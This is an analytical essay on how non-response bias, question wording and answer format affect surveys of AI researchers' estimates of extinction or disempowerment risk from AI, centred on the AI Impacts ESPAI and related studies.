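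The team looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents, and the share of women was 66% as large. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invited author, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Response rates within the field therefore vary by more than the difference between 17% and 13% that would be enough to move the median.

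The groups that responded less mostly gave similar answers to everyone else. Respondents in industry and academia both gave a median of 5%. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the field. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave a median of 10% on the direct questions about extinction, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America, so their low participation would pull the overall result down. The evidence on seniority is mixed. Among authors with more than 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same as in the full sample, but only 48% of people who had spent 20 years or more in their field did.

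Reweighting the sample by job, sex, region or citations would therefore change little. But reweighting corrects only for bias linked to those traits. If worried and calm professors of the same age at the same university respond at different rates, the sample can match the field on every trait the team looked up and still misrepresent the field's views on risk.

In 2022, Grace sent invitations under different combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford, MIRI, AI Impacts and none at all. All the combinations of logos had response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders, whereas the invitations with MIRI's logo should have had a higher rate if its name attracted many sympathisers. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because she sent small batches one after another, changed other parts of the email at the same time and favoured the versions that seemed to work. Even with equal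 rates, different people may have responded, since a logo that attracted ten sympathisers and put off ten critics would leave the rate unchanged.

People with a strong interest in AI risk are probably overrepresented among the respondents. Grace mentions that some safety researchers wrote in to make sure their colleagues had received the survey. The most persuasive check on whether this affected the results is to look at respondents who had barely thought about the subject. The survey asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the option for people with a particular interest. Those who chose "very little" or "a little", meaning that the topic had at most come up in conversation a few times, gave a median of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, the same as the whole sample, so the respondents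 with a strong interest cannot explain that figure.

The respondents who had thought little about AI risk may not represent all the authors who had thought little about it. Imagine 1,000 such authors, of whom 400 would say 5% and 600 would say 1%. If a fifth of the 400 and a tenth of the 600 reply, the survey receives 80 answers of 5% and 60 of 1%. The median answer is then 5%, while the median for all 1,000 is 1%. This gap arises without any activists in the group, because the less worried authors found the email slightly less worth answering. Removing enthusiasts from the sample would not recover the missing answers.

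### Pressing the people who did not reply

Müller and Bostrom tried to find out what non-respondents thought. Their covering letter had urged people to respond even if they considered the exercise futile or misguided, and 170 of about 549 responded (31%). They then chose 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and 17 from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors. They wrote to each one personally, explaining that a reply would help them understand the non-response bias.

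Three people answered. The two highly cited authors expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's mean and median. The conference participant expected it earlier than the group's mean but later than its median. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expect a later arrival, but that the sample was too small for a confident judgement. The design was good, but 25 of the 28 people did not answer even when pressed, and the published comparison covers only arrival dates, not the chance of catastrophe.

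Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, whose response rates give a better clue. Of the participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, 65% replied, and their mean probability of an existential catastrophe was 24%. Of the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, 10% replied, and their mean was 6%. The mean of all the answers was 18%, but the Oxford participants made up a far larger share of the answers than of the people invited. Weighting the four groups by the number of people invited lowers the mean to about 12%. Differences in response rates between the groups therefore account for about a third of the published figure, not counting any selection within the groups.

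One refusal on record came from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, who replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He regarded any discussion of imminent superintelligence as misguided. Dreyfus would presumably have given a very low probability if forced, but he objected to the question itself. A follow-up that presses people like him for a number will tend to get answers only from those whose objections are mild.

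*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger comparison. In 2019 the team surveyed researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 of 2,652 responded (20%). Only 296 of those responses entered the main analysis, mostly because the others lacked answers to the forecasting questions, so the effective response rate for the forecasts was 11%. A technical error had left some questions out of some forms. The team also collected public information on a random sample of 446 non-respondents. Respondents were more often academics (80% against 68%) and more often doctoral students (33% against 20%), and they had published less influential work. Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying level of bias in this, but their comparison, like the ESPAI's, cannot show whether non-respondents held different opinions, because a person's job title does not reveal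 what they think.

Another part of their study avoids that problem because the team already had the opinions of everyone it contacted. The team wrote again to the 352 people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI, and 84 responded. In 2016, the 49 whose forecasts the team could match had given a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2062, compared with 2058 for all the 2016 respondents. The team also scored each person's expectations of its long-run impact from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good). The 68 people who answered that question in both years had averaged 0.48 in 2016, compared with 0.52 for everyone who answered it then.

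The people who came back had nearly the same outlook as the group they came from. This is probably the best evidence available that opinions about AI's future have little effect on who responds, because it compares opinions rather than demographic traits. But the numbers are small, and an average can hide a difference in how probable people think the very worst outcome is. A more serious limitation is that everyone in the comparison had already agreed to take one such survey, so people who refuse every time, as Dreyfus probably would have, are missing from both groups.

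The gap between surveys gives a rough sense of how much uncertainty remains. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey found a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, while the ESPAI found 5% in 2016 and 2022 among authors from the same two conferences. Most of the 2019 respondents read a different definition of advanced AI, and opinions may have changed between surveys. Differences in who chose to reply could also account for the three-point gap.

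### The critics and Grace's reply

The critics whom Scientific American interviewed had responded to the survey invitation in different ways. Dietterich refused because of the outlook behind many of the questions, and refusals of that kind cause bias. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she does not generally answer strangers who ask her to do more work. Her reason has no obvious connection to her views on extinction, so refusals like hers may cause little bias. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, because he thought the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. His answers are in the data, so at least some people who dislike the questions do complete them.

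Mitchell suspected that the survey attracts junior people and people keen to be heard. The comparison of citation counts supports her suspicion about junior people, but suggests that their overrepresentation makes little difference to the result. She also complained that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. This omission affected who was invited, so even a 100% response rate would not have corrected it.

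Other critics in the article pointed to the funding that AI Impacts has received from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has made AI risk one of its priorities. Grace answered that she could hardly refute a complaint about who the organisers were, but that she had written a detailed case against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct. In the AI Impacts *FAQ* she adds that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents to reduce non-response bias, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on that while trying to create the bias. This is a fair reply to the accusation of deliberate distortion, but people who distrust the movement may still be less likely to respond once they recognise the organisers.

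Grace argues that there are too few people like Dietterich to matter. The 2024 invitation included a link where people could explain why they did not want to take part. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did, and 2 of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace takes this as a hint that opinions might explain about 10% of non-response, though she considers even that unlikely.

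Her conclusion follows if the 10% is right. Suppose that a tenth of the non-respondents in 2023 refused because of their opinions, that all of them would have answered 0%, and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. The share of the field giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance would then fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would stay at 5%. But the 10% comes from a dozen volunteers who were interested enough in the survey to explain why they were not taking it. Grace also admits that an excuse such as lack of time can hide an opinion, since a more worried person might have found the time.

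Her reply is convincing against the strongest form of the criticism, that activists filled in the survey and produced the 5%, but less so against the possibility that ordinary researchers who see little risk are slightly less likely to respond. None of the ESPAI's checks could have detected such a difference, and a very small one would be enough to put the median among all researchers below 5%.

### Designs that would measure the bias

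Grace herself suggests one of the better tests, which is to pay some people much more than $50 and see how the answers change. Suppose the organisers offer $50 to one random group, and 15% respond, with a mean estimate of 9%. They offer $500 to another random group, and 45% respond, with a mean of 6%. Because the groups are random, about 15% of the $500 group would have responded for $50 anyway, with a mean of about 9%. The additional 30% who responded must then have a mean of about 4.5%, since (0.45 × 6 − 0.15 × 9) ÷ 0.30 = 4.5. The organisers would have learned what many people who don't respond for $50 think, provided that the money affects who answers and not what they say. At that response rate, a $500 group of 300 people would cost $67,500, which is less than AI Impacts already spends on payments.

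The organisers could also mention catastrophic risk in a random half of the invitations. A difference in the answers between the two halves would show how strongly the topic affects who responds. They could test the effect of the logos in the same way, as long as they fix the groups in advance and compare the estimates as well as the response rates.

In an intensive follow-up, the organisers would draw perhaps 300 non-respondents at random and spend heavily on them, with telephone calls, large payments and a single-question form, instead of sending everyone a sixth reminder. Suppose 70% of them reply, and 30% of those put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 45% of the original respondents. If those who still do not reply resemble those who replied to the follow-up, the share in the whole field is about 32%. Without any assumption about them, the 210 extra answers narrow the possible range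 from 7%–92% to 25%–50%, apart from sampling error.

The follow-up also has to pursue people who are hard to get answers from. *Science and survey management* discusses a large American survey whose final phase concentrated on areas with many remaining cases and on people who were more likely to respond. This tends to produce more interviews at a lower cost, but the people easiest to persuade may be the most like the existing respondents. Reluctant respondents, however, could give careless answers to end the calls. Olson, Feng and Witt (2008), in *When do nonresponse follow-ups improve or reduce data quality?*, wrote that survey researchers had worried about this for at least four decades without settling it. Keeping the form to one question should help.

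Two open letters on AI safety attracted many signatures in 2023. Without contacting anyone, AI Impacts could check what share of respondents and of non-respondents had signed either letter. If signatories were three times as common among respondents, that would be direct evidence of selection by opinion. The check would reveal little about sceptics, who had no comparable letter to sign.

Even a perfect follow-up would need a way to record an answer like Dreyfus's. If a form accepts only percentages, people who reject the question will either not respond or give numbers they do not believe. An option such as "I do not think this question has a meaningful answer" would let the organisers count these people and see whether they are a handful of well-known critics or a substantial part of the field.

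## How much does the wording of the question change the answer?

Respondents may give a different probability if the organisers change a few words of the question. AI Impacts assigns its versions of a question at random, so groups of several hundred respondents should have nearly the same beliefs on average. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording must be the cause.

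### Three versions of the extinction question

Near the end of the 2023 ESPAI, each respondent gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had three versions. In the general version, the cause was "future AI advances", and in the control version it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version added "within the next 100 years" to the general wording. The table shows the results from Grace and colleagues, along with the answers to an earlier question in which all respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes.

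| Version | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", one of five outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The medians for the general and control versions are incoherent. If people lose control of AI and it wipes out humanity, AI advances have caused human extinction, so that scenario counts under the general version too. The general version also covers catastrophes in which people keep control of the AI, such as a terrorist group using it to design a virus. The general probability should therefore be at least as high as the control probability, but its median was only half as high. No respondent saw both versions, so none contradicted herself, but two groups with the same coherent beliefs would not have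 given these answers.

The gap of 3.2 points between the means is unlikely to be due to chance. If the wording had no effect, a gap that large would arise less than 1% of the time with groups of this size and answers this spread out. The 2022 survey also had medians of 5% for the general version and 10% for the control version, with about 150 people answering each.

The doubled median makes the effect look larger than it is. The share of people who gave at least 10% rose only four points, from 47% for the general version to 51% for the control version. Because respondents favour round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when that share passes one half.

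The mean answer was lower for the 100-year version than for the general one, as it should be, but only by about a tenth. Either respondents expect most of the danger to come within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the deadline. Adding a version with a ten-year deadline would help distinguish these explanations. If the answers hardly fell, respondents would probably be ignoring deadlines.

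### Why a narrower event can seem likelier

The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone. In 1982, psychologists tested for it among 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension and invasion together.

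The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that people could not have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion", because each group saw only one of the statements. That reading would have made their answers coherent. Similarly, ESPAI respondents had no reason to read "future AI advances" as excluding a loss of control, because the general version never mentioned control.

Naming a cause probably changes the answer because it makes the outcome easier to imagine. A forecaster who hadn't thought of Poland might see no reason for the superpowers to break off relations. Similarly, a researcher who reads "future AI advances" has to work out for herself how they could lead to extinction, while the phrase "human inability to control" gives her one way it could happen.

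Another experiment from the same research supports this explanation. When students compared two statements about a man in a health survey, 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. The share making this error fell to 29% when the age given was a different man's and so had nothing to do with the heart attack.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their theory, a person judges the probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative A as

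P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s is "support", the strength of the evidence and examples that come to mind. Suppose that "AI causes extinction" brings to mind 5 units of support and "AI does not cause extinction" brings to mind 95. The judged probability is then 5%. If mentioning a loss of control doubles the support for extinction to 10 units and the alternative stays at 95, the judged probability rises to 10 ÷ 105, or about 9.5%, although the respondent has learned nothing new.

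Support theory mainly predicts that people judge an event likelier when the ways it could happen are spelled out, and that their separate estimates for the parts add up to more than their estimate for the whole. The ESPAI result is more extreme, because a single part got a higher estimate than the whole. The conjunction fallacy describes that case directly, while support theory suggests why naming a cause could raise the estimate so much.

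Experts show these effects too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes. The average was 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these must happen, so the averages should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%.

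Perhaps the respondents took the question as a hint that the outcome was likely. An AI researcher might assume that the organisers would not ask about losing control of AI unless informed people took the idea seriously. Redelmeier and colleagues considered this objection and found that it could not fully explain their results. If merely asking about an outcome made it seem more likely, the answers should also add up to more than 100% when there are only two possible outcomes. But when the researchers asked some medical students how likely the patient was to survive his stay in hospital and others how likely he was to die, the average answers were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. The Tel Aviv physicians also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes. ESPAI respondents may not have known that other versions of the question existed, so hints could still have had some effect on their answers.

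The control version is also grammatically awkward, and some people may have read it as asking how likely extinction would be if humans were unable to control AI. That probability can easily be higher than the general one, and anyone who gave it would have misunderstood the question rather than committed a fallacy. AI Impacts tested its questions on people who described their thinking aloud, which should reduce such misreadings but cannot rule them out.

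Some psychologists doubt that these errors reveal much about how people reason. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins discusses the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many of them disappear when the question is about frequencies. When a version of the heart attack problem asked for percentages, 65% of students gave the combination a higher figure than the heart attack alone. When the question asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did. AI Impacts could ask in how many of 100 possible futures AI destroys humanity, and in how many of those a loss of control is the cause. The answers would almost certainly be coherent. But respondents could make them coherent by either raising the general estimate or lowering the loss-of-control estimate, so the incoherence alone doesn't show which estimate is wrong.

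Answers from mostly the same people show a larger discrepancy. The average across the three direct versions is about 17%, but the mean for an "extremely bad" outcome, one of five in another question, was 9%. Extinction and anything similar would presumably count as extremely bad, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. The question with five outcomes also assumed that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should if anything raise the estimate. It seems unlikely that a gap this large arose because respondents thought AI might destroy humanity before reaching that level, or that disempowerment might not be extremely bad.

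Support theory offers a better explanation because it predicts that a hypothesis seems less likely when its alternatives are spelled out. The question with five outcomes listed four alternatives to an extremely bad outcome, whereas the direct versions listed none. Redelmeier and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked doctors at Stanford to diagnose a young woman with abdominal pain. Doctors gave gastroenteritis an average probability of 31% when the form listed one other diagnosis and "none of the above", but 16% when it listed four other diagnoses.

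### Tasks, occupations and dates

Wording has a much stronger effect on answers to the ESPAI's questions about timing. Some respondents estimated when machines will outperform human workers at every task, and others estimated when they will do so in every occupation. In 2023, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Since occupations consist of tasks, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The gap was over 60 years in 2016 and 2022 as well.

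Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ. Only the version about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people who expect wars or other disasters might have given a later date for occupations. Before answering the version about occupations, respondents also estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could replace. Thinking about a surgeon or a mathematician may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Some people may also have pictured employers actually replacing their workers, although both versions told them to consider only what would be feasible.

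The answer format has a large effect too. The 50% point for tasks was 17 years away when respondents gave years for three set probabilities, but 34 years away when they gave probabilities for three set years. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. The headline date of 2047 would have been about 2040 if they had used only the first format, and about 2057 if they had used only the second.

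Even these dates depend on decisions that analysts make after the survey closes. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

These effects matter for estimates of catastrophe by a given date. Suppose a respondent thinks AI can destroy humanity only after machines can do everything people do, and that the chance is 5% once they can. To estimate the risk by 2050, she must first estimate how likely such machines are by then. Going by the combined answers, that probability is slightly over 50% if she thinks of tasks, but well below 50% if she thinks of occupations.

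The change between surveys is more reliable than any of the dates. If a wording makes dates too late by a similar amount in both years, most of the error cancels out when one year's date is subtracted from the other's. From 2022 to 2023, the combined date for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. For tasks, even the answer format that produced later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the 37 years from the two formats combined in 2022.

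### What counts as a catastrophe?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming that organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks, the experts on average put the probability of a catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

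This sounds far more alarming than the ESPAI's 5% for all of future history, partly because harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. A loss of $100 billion is about $12 for each person alive, and treating it as equivalent to a million deaths values a life at $100,000. These thresholds help to explain why the average probability of a catastrophe from false or misleading information was 12.8%. Misinformation is unlikely to kill a million people by 2030, but it could more easily cost $100 billion or do great damage to democracy.

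Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. With the lower threshold, a "catastrophe" from those risks would have been close to certain. The researchers also warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line, and that the levels may not be equally severe across types of harm. For example, permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

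Saeri and colleagues cite much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, from forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths. Most of the Delphi risks got probabilities at least 28 times as high, for a death toll 800 times lower. Part of the difference comes from the tournaments having different participants and taking place earlier, but a reader who sees only the word "catastrophe" would not know that the definition had also changed.

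The panel rated the risks one at a time, which makes it hard to tell how likely the experts thought at least one catastrophe was. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance and are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 85% (1 − 0.9^18). If the risks all happen together or not at all, it is only 10%. With the panel's actual figures, the minimum is 21.5%, which was the highest estimate for a single risk, AI with dangerous capabilities.

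The panel's beliefs must lie somewhere between these extremes. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability, and they caution against inferring a high one, since the catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. An AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so a single scenario might contribute to several of the 18 results.

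Support theory gives a further reason for caution. Like the Tel Aviv physicians, the experts judged specific possibilities separately, and the physicians' estimates for a patient's four mutually exclusive outcomes added up to far more than 100%. If the experts overestimated each risk by the same proportion as the physicians, a stated 10% would correspond to about 6%. This is only an illustration, because the AI risks are not mutually exclusive.

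Asking experts to divide points among five levels could also push estimates up. An expert with no idea how bad a risk is might spread the points evenly, giving 20% to catastrophe. If a quarter of the experts did this and the rest gave 7%, the average would be just over 10%. But the five-outcome question in the ESPAI, which had the same potential problem, produced lower numbers than the direct questions.

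A better test would be to ask a random half of the panel for the probability that AI causes any catastrophe of this size by 2030. An average below 21.5% would mean that the estimates for individual risks were too high to fit the panel's estimate of the total risk. An average near 85% would mean that the experts consider a catastrophe, as the study defines it, very likely.

### Probability and worry

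In the 2024 University College London survey, researchers answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. No category came close to a majority. Only 3.4% of answers fell under existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for the impact on jobs.

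Existential risk ranks so low partly because of how the team defined the categories. Another 4.0% of answers fell under "alignment and control", which covers whether AI follows human values and stays under human control, and 1.0% fell under "disempowerment". Both categories are close to what the ESPAI's direct questions describe. If no answer counted twice, a category combining existential risk with alignment and control would have 7.4% of answers and rank fourth, just ahead of jobs. Responsible AI UK quotes the survey's main coder, Ananya Karanam, as acknowledging that "the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story", partly because of this larger group. But all three categories together come to at most 8.4%, so merging them would not make extinction a common answer.

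The ESPAI's results and these can both be true of the same people. A researcher might be 90% sure that AI will spread misinformation, think there is a 40% chance that it will put many people out of work, and give human extinction a 5% chance. If asked for her greatest worry, she might well name misinformation. If 100 researchers all gave these same answers, their median probability of extinction would be 5%, and none of them would name extinction as their greatest worry.

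The ESPAI itself contains evidence that researchers think this way. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, compared with 73% for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Respondents to both surveys were also hopeful overall. In the London survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. In the ESPAI, 68% considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

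The contrast between the two surveys raises doubt about the 5%. If a researcher ranked her worries by expected deaths, a 5% chance of extinction would count as about 400 million deaths, which few other worries could match. Perhaps people don't rank their worries this way, especially when one danger is remote and others are in the news. Or perhaps some respondents write 5% on a form without holding a belief that affects how they think about their field. The London survey can't distinguish these explanations because it had no question about probabilities. Asking the same people both questions, in random order, would be more informative.

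Scepticism about advanced AI explains only part of the low figure. In the London survey, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, though the survey did not define the term. Only 5% of these researchers named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and conceals their uncertainty and the variety of their views. They are right that a form asking for percentages leaves no room for concerns the organisers did not think of. But the ESPAI does reveal a good deal of uncertainty, since 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Asking for the "one thing" that worries someone most also conceals the variety of their views, because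 it leaves out all their other worries. In the headline of its article, Responsible AI UK asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI and answers "Our survey suggests not". The survey supports only the narrower claim that few of them consider it their greatest concern.

### Question order and "disempowerment"

Earlier questions can influence later answers. Everyone who reached the ESPAI's direct questions had already answered the one about five long-run outcomes, which also mentioned human extinction. Some respondents may have tried to stay consistent with their first number, so the similar medians do not independently confirm each other. However, the much higher means show that many people did not just repeat their first answer.

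According to AI Impacts, about half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. If the organisers assigned these questions at random, comparing the two halves would measure the effect of asking them first. Thinking about ordinary harms first might make extinction seem far-fetched, or it might make people gloomy and raise their estimates.

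The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* answered the same question before and after hearing the case that advanced AI threatens humanity and discussing it for about an hour. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, again exaggerating a modest change because the possible answers are far apart. Hearing arguments can be a good reason to change one's mind, so this is not a clean example of a framing effect. But some people may have felt social pressure to agree with the speaker, and a survey taken straight after a talk cannot separate the two explanations.

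The audience also read an instruction, which the ESPAI did not include, to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". A person who expects governments to intervene could reasonably give a much higher number under the Harvard wording without being more worried than an ESPAI respondent.

In the ESPAI, the most important ambiguity is the phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts added it to cover outcomes that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. As a result, the answers don't show how likely respondents think literal extinction is. A respondent who answers 5% might give disempowerment 4% and extinction only 1%. AI Impacts mentions some evidence that the share for extinction is low, since several respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments, and AI researchers seem to express more concern about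 those.

"Disempowerment" can also mean different things. One respondent might picture a few survivors in hiding, and another might picture comfortable people whose governments have handed every important decision to machines. The word "similarly" is meant to exclude mild cases, but respondents must decide how bad a loss of power has to be to resemble extinction. AI Impacts warns that shortening the phrase to "risk of extinction" can mislead, partly because the two outcomes may bring different causes to mind. Headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity contain this mistake. The organisers could fix this by asking a random group of respondents about extinction alone.

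### Which results survive rewording?

In all four versions of the ESPAI's question about catastrophe, more than half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance, and between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%. The median is fairly stable at 5% or 10%. The mean varies more, from 9% to 19%, so an article could make the same researchers sound twice as worried by quoting a different version.

An answer to a narrower question is an unreliable minimum for the answer to a broader one. AI Impacts argues that respondents as a group must put the total risk at 5% or more, because some put the risk within 100 years at 5% and others gave at least 5% to extinction from a loss of control. This would follow if the answers were coherent. But the control version's median was 10%, so the same reasoning implies a total of at least 10%, and the people who estimated the total directly gave a median of only 5%. The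 general version alone better supports the claim that the median is at least 5%.

Some opinions hardly depend on the wording. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave half the respondents an extra example of such research, about reducing bias in AI models. The two groups gave almost identical answers, even though the extra example could have attracted people who care more about discrimination than extinction. Overall, 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Respondents may find it easier to say whether society should do more of something than to estimate the probability of an event they have never seen.

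Rewording the question changes the estimated date of human-level AI, the number of Delphi risks above 10% and the rank of extinction among researchers' worries. The ESPAI's medians are more stable, but its four versions of the question show only that the 5% figure holds under small changes in wording. All four come from the same organisers, mention extinction and ask for percentages. Changing the kind of answer people give is a much harder test, and in at least one study of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages produced far lower estimates.

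## What do the percentages mean, and how should they be combined?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study that asked the public for odds, surveying several hundred people alongside the XPT. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They were college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US according to Williams, who helped write up the results. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed the institute's research director about the study in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

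The respondents first answered in percentages. Their median was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then went back to the same people, showed them the probabilities of eight or ten unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

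If AI researchers would do the same, the ESPAI's 5% is weak evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is. Karger suspects that people who give a small percentage often don't distinguish between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He also mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on a New York Times podcast that she was an optimist about AI before putting its chance of causing human extinction at about 15%. She may have meant only that extinction was unlikely.

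### Which answer did the public believe?

The experiment does not show that people believed the lower number. The institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so either could have caused the drop. Asking the same people again may also have suggested to some of them that their first answers were too high. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader thought the odds format would have a large effect even with few examples, because people mostly see odds used for remote chances, such as winning a lottery, and percentages used for events like elections. Another expected the list of very unlikely events to matter more.

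A follow-up supports the second reader. When the institute removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Someone who picks the lowest number on any list probably means that the risk is very low, and has no particular number in mind.

An answer of 1 in 15 million is also hard to believe. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would survive for more than a billion years on average, which is longer than animals have existed. Respondents to the public survey did not seem to expect this, since their median forecast for the year of human extinction was 2500. At a constant yearly risk, a 50% chance of extinction by 2500 implies a chance of about 11% by 2100, which is much closer to the original 5% than to 1 in 15 million. But the 2500 forecast conflicts with another of their answers. They expected only 9 billion more people to be born, which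 would take about 70 years at the current birth rate. A commenter on Williams's summary suggested that respondents had pictured an extinction scenario and written down the year they guessed it would happen.

The public's answers also vary between surveys that do not use odds. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that Americans' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. Most people have probably never had a definite belief about the probability of human extinction, so the format and the examples largely determine their answers.

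### Would AI researchers do the same?

Grace replies to this concern in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001%, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally write 0% or 1% rather than 5%. This is a good argument about people who round a tiny number they already have in mind, but it works less well for people who start with a feeling that extinction is "unlikely but possible" and look for a number to match. On a scale from 0 to 100, 5% is a natural choice for them, and it was the public's median answer before respondents saw the examples.

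Her next argument is that if 5% means less than 1%, it is unclear what higher answers such as 10% and 50% mean. If those are taken literally, many researchers believe the risk is above 10% and hardly any believe it is around 5%, which would be strange. A distorted scale, on which 15% means "low" (as it may have for Khan), could explain some of the higher answers, but it is a far-fetched explanation for answers of 30% or more, which are hard to reconcile with a belief that the risk is one in a million.

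The high answers also make the mean much less sensitive than the median to confusion about small probabilities. On the ESPAI's general question about extinction or disempowerment in 2023, 53% of respondents gave less than 10%. If all of them had meant zero, the mean would have fallen from 16.2% to no lower than about 11%, but the median, which headlines usually quote, would have fallen to zero.

Grace also notes that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that the lower answers might not be the more reliable ones. The weaknesses of the public's second set of answers support the second point. She also argues that people who think about AI risk for a long time should come across other unlikely events and lower their estimates. Yet respondents who had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought gave similar or slightly higher numbers. This comparison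 is weaker evidence, because people who consider the risk high have more reason to keep thinking about it.

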